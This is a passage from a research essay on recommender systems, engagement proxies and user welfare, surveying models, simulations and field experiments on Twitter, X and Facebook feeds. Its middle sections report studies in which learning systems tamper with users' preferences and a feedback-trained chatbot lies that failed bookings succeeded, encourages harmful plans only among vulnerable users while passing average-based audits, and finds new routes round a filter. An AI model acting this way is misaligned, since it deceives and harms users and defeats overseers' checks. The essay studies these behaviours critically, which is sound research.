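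A film service might work similarly. Suppose its proxy gives 100 points when a user watches a film they love and 5 points for an evening spent browsing, because browsing is how people find films. A user who has just seen a film they love stays away for the rest of the month. Recommending that film earns 100 points over 30 evenings, or 3.3 per evening, while keeping the user browsing earns 5, so the service scores higher if it never shows the film. This result depends on the long absence. If happy users came back after a fortnight, recommending the film would earn 7.1 points per evening.

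Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, found a related effect in a simulated society. Its members play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Members look for a new partner only when their current one cheats, and a recommender suggests the replacement. Carvalho counted each change of partner as engagement. A recommender that always suggested cheaters produced the most engagement, and one that always suggested cooperators produced the least, because satisfied members stopped looking. Recommenders he trained to maximise engagement usually left the society worse off than those he trained to promote cooperation.

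### Users who watch more than they want to

These examples do little to explain why a person would keep using something that makes them worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer an explanation that doesn't blame the platform's motives. They compare the platform to a party host who sees guests empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although some of them were hoping somebody would take it away.

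In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has an impulsive side (system 1) and a forward-looking side (system 2). Each item has probability $p$ (the "moreishness" of the content) of appealing to system 1, and if it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically. System 2 gets an average value of $\bar{v}$ from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. For every item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

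A session therefore has two phases. System 2 is interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then system 1 keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, which are worth nothing to system 2. Expected session length $T$ and expected benefit $S$ are

$E[T] = \dfrac{1}{1-q} + \dfrac{p}{1-p}$

$E[S] = \dfrac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \dfrac{pW}{1-p}$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The following numbers assume $\bar{v} = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, so system 2 is interested for five items on average.

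| Moreishness ($p$) | Items viewed | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, making content more moreish (harder to stop consuming) lengthens sessions and reduces the user's benefit, until the user abruptly quits. They prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

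Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the platform instead keeps $p$ at 0 and finds content that interests system 2 for nine items, the user again views nine items, but the benefit is 18 instead of 6. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show when this matters. If the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises benefit, then either it is more moreish, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. But if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as possible. They suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. If satisfaction rises with session length at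 first and then falls, the content probably has high value but is also very moreish. (Field experiments have since measured gaps between engagement and what users say they want.)

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly treats what people do as evidence of what they want. The extra nine items in a 14-item session serve neither the platform's aim nor the user's forward-looking side. This may be the clearest mathematical example of a bad outcome that nobody chose on reflection, and it comes from a mistaken inference rather than from a goal of the software.

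### Whether satisfying preferences is the right target

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, but not everyone accepts this kind of assumption. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that even addicts' behaviour reflects their preferences, and if they are right, the person who watches 14 items wanted to watch that many.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question the target itself. They write that a recommender is usually said to estimate people's preferences and then find items that satisfy them. This account justifies the system morally as well as describing it technically, because it assumes that satisfying preferences makes people better off. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that later work in the behavioural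 sciences and philosophy has contradicted. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, also trace the design of these systems to welfare economics. They say the standard task of finding the most relevant items for a user is close to revealed preference, the idea that choices show what people want. They are more optimistic than Khosrowi and Beck, and think also counting the interests of creators, platforms and society can improve the approach.

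If Khosrowi and Beck are right, a better preference model would not be enough to justify a recommender. Their objection also makes gaps between proxy and target harder to measure. The invented example has an exact formula for "benefit", but on a real platform, researchers who disagree about welfare may also disagree about where benefit peaks or whether it has started to fall.

### Brains, organisations and machines

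*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that Goodhart's law describes a single process, which it calls proxy failure, found in brains, organisations, evolution and machine learning. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for rat tails. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the money.

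John and colleagues describe a "regulator" that has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select "agents". They say that pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that are partly independent of the goal. They expect more complex systems to offer more of these ways, but acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

John and colleagues conclude that proxy failure requires neither intentions nor awareness, so the agents don't have to be people, or even active. In the social media case, the regulator is the company, the proxy is clicks or time on the platform, and the agents are the videos. A video doesn't try to get clicks, but the system promotes the videos that get them. John and colleagues explain addiction in a similar way. The brain uses dopamine signals as a rough guide to what is valuable, and some drugs raise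 those signals directly. This strengthens the brain's representations of drug use at the expense of others, without any intent on the part of the representations.

The pressure doesn't always corrupt the proxy. A regulator that is itself under selection may have to keep its proxy close to its real goal, as when a company loses users because its feed has become unpleasant. A regulator that faces few such constraints can keep a bad proxy for a long time, which is one reason targets in public services have such a poor reputation.

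The journal published the article with commentaries, some of them critical. One denies that two of the biological examples, runaway sexual selection and competition between newborn marsupials, are failures. Another argues that counting dead rats in Hanoi was one of many exploitative practices through which the French tried to build an ideal new France in Asia, rather than a faulty proxy. A third says that the problem in academia has gone further than John and colleagues describe, with outsiders exploiting the measures used to judge researchers.

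The first two objections point to a real weakness, because nobody can say a proxy has failed without first saying what it was for. John and colleagues accept that animals may not represent the goals biologists attribute to them, and treat those goals as a useful way to explain behaviour. For a recommender, the choice of goal can change whether the proxy counts as having failed. A feed that keeps someone awake until two in the morning may be a failure if the goal was to entertain them and a success if it was to sell advertising.

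### From a wrong objective to a goal

A gap between watch time and benefit shows that watch time was the wrong objective for anyone who cares about benefit, and may show that the system promotes something its engineers didn't intend. But it doesn't show that the system has a goal beyond the one they gave it, because a system that only maximises a badly chosen number will produce the same gap.

In the invented example, watch time is usefulness plus compulsion, $u + c$, and the user's benefit is $u - c^2/10$. At $x = 12$, both $u$ and $c$ are 12, so watch time is 24 and the benefit is −2.4. Suppose engineers now cap compulsion at 5, and the learning loop can raise usefulness separately. If the loop is pursuing watch time, it can get back to 24 by raising usefulness to 19, which brings the user's benefit to 19 − 2.5 = 16.5. The metric and the watch time are the same as before, so the loop was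 not aiming at the earlier harm.

As with the company that removed angry posts, new forms of compulsion that got round the cap would suggest a separate goal only if more useful videos would have raised watch time just as easily. That is hard to establish. John and colleagues note that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to be easier than actions which also serve the goal. If compulsive videos are easier to make or find than useful ones, a loop that optimises only for watch time will also keep returning to them.

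## Simulations in which a system learns to change its users

A learning system can raise watch time by finding videos that suit its users better, or by turning its users into people who watch more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media feeds already change their users in this way. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he says the way to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. According to Computing's *Social media*, he repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures and added that these algorithms already change what people take in more successfully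 than any dictator in history.

A recommender can get more clicks from predictable users. Suppose one user clicks on 50% of left-wing posts and 50% of right-wing ones, while another clicks on 90% and 10%. On a random feed with equal numbers of each, both click on half the posts. But a recommender that knows their tastes can get a 90% click rate from the second user by showing only left-wing posts, and at most 50% from the first.

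Russell's claim is best treated as a hypothesis, because the passage contains an argument but no measurements. According to the 2021 forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but it is doubtful that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it might be swamped by noise or by the much easier gain from showing people what they like now. The post also points out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can change their later clicks without changing what they want. A commenter replied that Facebook had experimented with using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, which could at least in theory reward the system for changing users.

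### Short-sighted learners under selection

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They found that an obvious safeguard, giving the learner credit only for its current response, can fail.

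In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Cooperation therefore earns more over many rounds, but a learner that optimises only its current reward should always defect, and the ordinary short-sighted learners almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this loop, the learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying. Each learner still optimised only its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate had better scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

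Even without an outer loop, a short-sighted learner sometimes cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A Q-learner mostly repeats its last move, so its estimates come mostly from rounds in which it cooperated after cooperating, which scores 0, or defected after defecting, which scores −½. Cooperation therefore gets the higher estimate, although switching to defection would score more in the current round.

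A/B testing is also an outer loop. X's ranker only predicts a user's next action, but a company that keeps whichever version gets the most engagement after several weeks may keep one that has changed its users' habits. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner inherited the effects of another's behaviour. This worked in the small tests but not in a more realistic simulation of a news service.

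In that simulation, showing an article always raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders. With the outer loop, accuracy rose sooner and readers' interests shifted faster and further. When accuracy was equal and above 60%, the outer loop still produced a larger shift. The simulation was designed so that interests would shift even without the outer loop, and the experiment found that selection increased the shift.

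The simulated audience usually narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. A news service can therefore end up with predictable readers by driving the others away, without changing anyone's mind. This matters for Russell's claim because an audience can become more extreme without any individual reader becoming more extreme.

### Preferences that pay better

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted recommenders with ones that plan. In its simulation, preferences and posts were directions on a circle, and engagement was highest when a user's preference and a post pointed the same way. All the users started with preferences near 130°. Users with preferences around 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended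 to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

The researchers scored each recommender's posts by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed on a random feed.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
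| Planning, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, using posts that would have been worth nothing to users with their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less, and the random feed shifted them in the opposite direction. So a change in users' preferences is poor evidence that a recommender planned it.

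The penalty in the bottom row applies to posts that would not have suited users' original or random-feed preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than when the recommender planned freely, and about 8% lower than with the short-sighted recommender. YouTube's engineers counted a gain of 0.17% in their main metric as a success, so a company might not consider either loss slight.

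Carroll and colleagues simulated both the recommenders and the users in their experiment. They say that they chose a set-up in which a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, that not all real settings are like this, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research centre, nevertheless said the study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

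### Showing the other side first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a case closer to Russell's political example. They define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's preferences because the change raises its later reward. An ordinary recommender can have an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions, so tampering could increase its reward. The simulation tested whether a learning system would discover this strategy.

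The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scores a point for each click. There are five users, including a "strong left" one who starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance can't rise above 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarisation, and they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

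To see why tampering increases clicks, suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing posts yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first yields an average of only 0.7 clicks from those seven, but raises the chance of a click on each of the remaining 23 posts to 75%. The expected total is 0.7 + 17.25, or about 18 clicks. A recommender optimised only for the next click would never show the first right-wing post, because that post has a 10% chance of a click and a left-wing post has a 40% chance.

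A Q-learner that weighted future clicks almost as heavily as present ones did learn the strategy. With left-wing users, it showed left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, while it learned their tastes. It then showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mainly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated users who were not in its training data the same way. Retraining it several times gave much the same result.

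The word "because" in the definition of user tampering needs a test of its own. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine putting the same learning process in a world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. If $\pi$ is the policy it learns in the real world and $\pi'$ is the one it would learn in the imaginary world, the recommender exploits user tampering if there is some situation $s$ in which

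$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)$

This is the adaptation test applied to a single causal link. If the learner showed right-wing posts only to polarise the user, its policy should no longer include them once they don't polarise anyone. As with Kenton and colleagues' test, the direction of the difference matters, because a difference could also arise if a recommender were avoiding an influence. The simulation's centrist user came close to providing this comparison, because opposing posts did not polarise centrists. The learner mostly showed that user centrist posts from the start.

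A much cruder recommender got about as many clicks as the Q-learner, but by the definition it does not exploit user tampering. It picked posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. By chance, about three of its first ten posts came from the opposing side, so it polarised left-wing and right-wing users a little and then benefited from it. It does not meet the definition because it would have followed the same rule in a world without polarisation.

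Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their learner kept settling on the harmful strategy when a safer one would have earned nearly as much reward. Their concern is reasonable, but the small difference also gives some support to the forum post's objection. If tampering adds so little in a simulation built to reward it, a noisier system might never learn to do it. The researchers also deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, whereas companies use neural networks that have no such guarantee.

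### Learning whom to flatter

Looking ahead matters a great deal in these simulations of feeds, but language models can learn to exploit their users in a conversation of one or two turns. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback and repeated the cycle.

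Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with political opinions, however extreme. In one set of conversations, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then ran therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions of themselves and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention that the user was gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, it scored no worse than the original model. An auditor who looked only at averages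 could therefore miss the behaviour, even though 2% of 100 million users is two million people.

The researchers also tried to block the bad behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Reaching the same outcome by another route is a sign of a goal. Here, the outcome was a good rating, which the researchers had chosen as the reward, and the training process found the new route, rather than a finished model adapting by itself.

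When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot reason in private before answering, it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Read literally, this reasoning sometimes shows an intention to manipulate people for their own good. The researchers are cautious about this literal reading because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

These users were also artificial. The researchers call the set-up for one set of conversations unrealistic, because users who took the harmful advice had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. They argue that the results matter if even a small group of real users gives similar feedback. That seems plausible, especially since OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

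### Competing for an audience

Unlike Williams and colleagues' experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) involved competition for approval. Pairs of sales pitches, election statements or social media posts about a news article competed for the approval of an audience of 20 simulated people. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the winning messages. In some versions, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message.

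In nine of ten comparisons, the trained model produced more harmful content than the original. The most striking increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The trained model's posts beat the original's 57.5% of the time. Some of the other percentage increases reflect very few messages. The same model's misleading sales pitches rose by 39.6%, from 0.91% to 1.27%, or about four more per thousand.

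Llama was the exception. Its social media posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Competing for attention therefore doesn't always increase disinformation, even in this simulation.

It is also unclear whether the falsehoods helped the messages win. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The audience is unlikely to have preferred a post because of two extra deaths. It may have preferred specific, vivid posts, and a model trained to write them will sometimes make up details. In that case the falsehoods are incidental, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. Comparing true and false posts that are equally vivid could settle this.

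El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This shows that some of what the models learned about persuasion carries over to humans. The test did not separate misleading descriptions from honest ones, so it doesn't show that people reward deception.

### Familiar harms with no learner behind them

All of these experiments include a process that learns to get more of some reward, so any harm could be due to that process. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal social network without one. Language models with different personas could post, repost and follow one another, and nothing trained the platform to hold their attention.

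Three well-known problems appeared anyway. Users mostly followed people like themselves, a small elite got most of the visibility, and politically extreme users had disproportionate influence. In the simulation, this pattern came from whom the users chose to follow and what they chose to repost. A researcher who found the same pattern on a commercial platform could easily conclude that the feed was promoting extremists to get clicks.

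The artificial users may have exaggerated this. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave online and may reproduce the behaviour it describes, and El and Zou cite several studies on how such simulations can misrepresent real behaviour. But the result doesn't have to match a real network to weaken the inference that a feed's optimisation is to blame for a harm. That inference requires evidence that there is less of the harm without the optimisation.

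Both explanations can be true at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* rejects the choice between "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity", because design and behaviour together cause many such problems. In one example, American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. The politicians learned from that attention, and the platform only had to keep responding in the same way.

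### From simulated users to real ones

Simulations can show that a system can learn a strategy under stated conditions, but not that a deployed system uses it, because the researchers choose those conditions, including how users respond. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, for example, if seeing opposing views made people more moderate, showing right-wing posts to left-wing users would only lose clicks.

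For the strong-left user, a single opposing post loses 0.3 clicks at first but increases total clicks if it raises the click rate on the 29 remaining posts from 40% to just over 41%. A standard statistical test could detect a difference that small despite the noise with about 38,000 users in each group, and large platforms have far more users than that.

Tracing the effect to its cause would be much harder with a real user. The simulated user saw 30 posts from three sources, while a real user may see thousands in a month and is also affected by events outside the platform. A planning system would have to connect a click in March with a post in January. Williams and colleagues tried training their chatbot over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, apparently because training became unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as multi-step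 training methods improve.

A system such as YouTube's, which learns from behaviour over a session, isn't rewarded for a change in taste that takes weeks to raise engagement. But a two-month A/B test compares total engagement, so it can favour a version that changes its users even if no person or model has identified which posts changed them. If real feeds do change people in ways that raise engagement, this kind of selection, which Krueger and colleagues call the outer loop, therefore seems a more likely cause than a deliberate-looking strategy like the Q-learner's. It can also happen when the ranking model itself is short-sighted, so short-sighted models are a weaker safeguard than they appear.

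Both routes depend on how much real people's later behaviour changes in response to what they see, which is hard for outsiders to measure. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that studies using browser extensions are expensive and need willing participants, and that platforms increasingly restrict access. It therefore uses simulated users to compare possible improvements to a feed before testing them on people. The companies could measure the effect directly by tracking users for some months after an A/B test ends and everyone is back on the same feed.

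## Field experiments and surveys on what users want

Outside researchers can't run A/B tests on a platform's own servers, but they can pay people to install a browser extension, change a setting or leave an app for a few weeks. Because the people and feeds are real, researchers don't have to simulate users' reactions. The experiments can measure whether a feed shows people what they say they want.

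### What Twitter showed people and what they asked for

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten tweets a chronological feed would have shown, which were the most recent from accounts the person followed.

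Participants then judged all these tweets in random order. They described the emotions each author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also reported how partisan and hostile the tweet was, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each political side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, a measure of reflective preference.

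The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
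| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most here. If answers about individual tweets followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 would mean that people preferred a random tweet from the ranked feed to one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service, so people spent more time on a feed whose tweets they said they wanted barely more than those in the chronological feed, and whose political tweets they wanted less.

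Readers felt happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because companies test their algorithms for user retention and a pleasant feed should bring people back.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

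The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People who get the feed they ask for may therefore see less hostility mainly because they see less of their opponents.

Milli and colleagues report a contrasting result from Facebook, where the economist Amanda Agan and her co-authors found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preferences reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party more deliberately than their own race or religion.

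The designers of the third feed also had to decide how to order tied tweets, which were common because about twenty tweets shared three possible scores. Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random. When they instead took hostility into account, the feed showed much less hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side. Both versions fit the participants' answers equally well, so those answers don't determine a single best feed.

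The study has several limitations. It captured each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half the tweets available for the third feed, and a platform could choose from far more. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

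### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how prominent hostile posts were in people's "For You" feeds on X. Their browser extension sent the posts in these feeds to a language model, which checked for eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. For a week during the 2024 US election campaign, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. The study had 1,256 people who completed it.

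Before the experiment, hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. Moving them down the feed made people feel 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and adding more made them feel 2.5 points cooler. In surveys inside the feed, the first change lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and the second raised it by about the same amount. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

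Neither change had a statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. People whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. That part of the experiment included 727 people, too few to tell whether these differences were due to chance or were real losses in engagement.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A feed optimised for engagement might therefore promote hostile posts because they are political rather than because they are hostile. This can't explain everything, though, because Milli and colleagues found more anger in the ranked feed even when they compared only political tweets.

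The experiment didn't test whether X's learning loop would push hostile posts back up. The extension rearranged posts after X had ranked them, and a few hundred participants barely change the data X uses to train its model.

### Values, likes and replies

The study that Ziv Epstein discussed with 404 Media, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, appeared in August 2026. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts these people followed, then worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

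They compared these results with people's own values using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Posts from the accounts people followed had a moderate correlation of 0.30 with their values. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15, so the ranking tended to favour values that people considered less important.

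| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain much of the mismatch. People usually like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. When someone replies to an annoying post, the algorithm shows them more posts like it, which attract further replies.

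The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The data on participants' own actions cover 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these would be replies. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally. A repeat of the main study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

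### Switching the algorithm off and on

None of these studies measured how a feed affects people over months. In the largest attempt to do so, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to move thousands of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but that their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not change detectably.

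Some readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce the spread of unreliable news, so the comparison group was not using Facebook's usual feed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, raised a different problem: switching an algorithm off may not undo the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test switching in both directions.

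Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no significant effect on political opinions, although this part of the experiment had about three times as many people. Neither switch significantly affected partisanship, hostility between the parties or well-being.

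People who switched to the ranked feed also started following different accounts. After seven weeks, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If they went back to the chronological feed, it would contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. This helps explain why turning the algorithm off changed so little, because people keep seeing the accounts they found through it. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could account for part of the asymmetry.

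This is real-world evidence that recommendations can have a lasting effect on what users do, which the simulations had to assume. It is not evidence of user tampering, because Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether people with more conservative views or subscriptions became more profitable users.

The political direction of the change could also reflect the company's choices. Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous autumn. But they cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before he owned it.

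### Time people would rather not spend

A person can want to see each post in a feed and still wish they had stopped an hour earlier. Economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for this conflict in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment that tracked how long about 2,000 American smartphone users spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could set daily limits on their own use of each app. They used these apps 22 minutes less per day on average, a fall of 16%, although nobody paid them to cut back. Someone who already uses an app exactly as much as they want has no reason to limit their use tomorrow, so this suggests that part of the participants' ordinary use went against their own plans.

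The researchers studied habit by paying some participants to use the apps less for three weeks. These participants continued to use them less after the payments ended. If use on one day had no influence on use the next, their use should have returned to normal immediately.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps, that would be about 47 minutes. The estimate is roughly twice the reduction that the limits produced, so it relies heavily on the model. It also doesn't isolate the effect of recommenders, since people can waste time in a web browser or on messages from friends without any ranking algorithm.

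The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a forward-looking side.

### People who would pay for everyone to leave

Social pressure can keep people on an app even if they have perfect self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, which is the usual way to measure what a product is worth to its users. They then asked how much the students would pay, or have to be paid, for other students at their university to leave as well. The students had a financial incentive to answer honestly, because their answers could affect what happened to them.

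In their 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues found that users wanted an average of about $59 to quit TikTok while others stayed on it, but would pay about $28 for everyone to quit, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were about $47 and $10. The payment users want for quitting on their own is the usual measure of an app's value, and it suggests that these apps make users better off. Their willingness to pay for everyone to quit suggests that they would be better off without the apps. The researchers conclude that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

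The two answers are consistent. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes and invitations that everyone else sees, but if everyone leaves, there is much less to miss. Staying can therefore be sensible for each student even though most of them dislike the result. This differs from the self-control problem that Allcott and colleagues studied, because a student in this position may use the app exactly as much as they planned.

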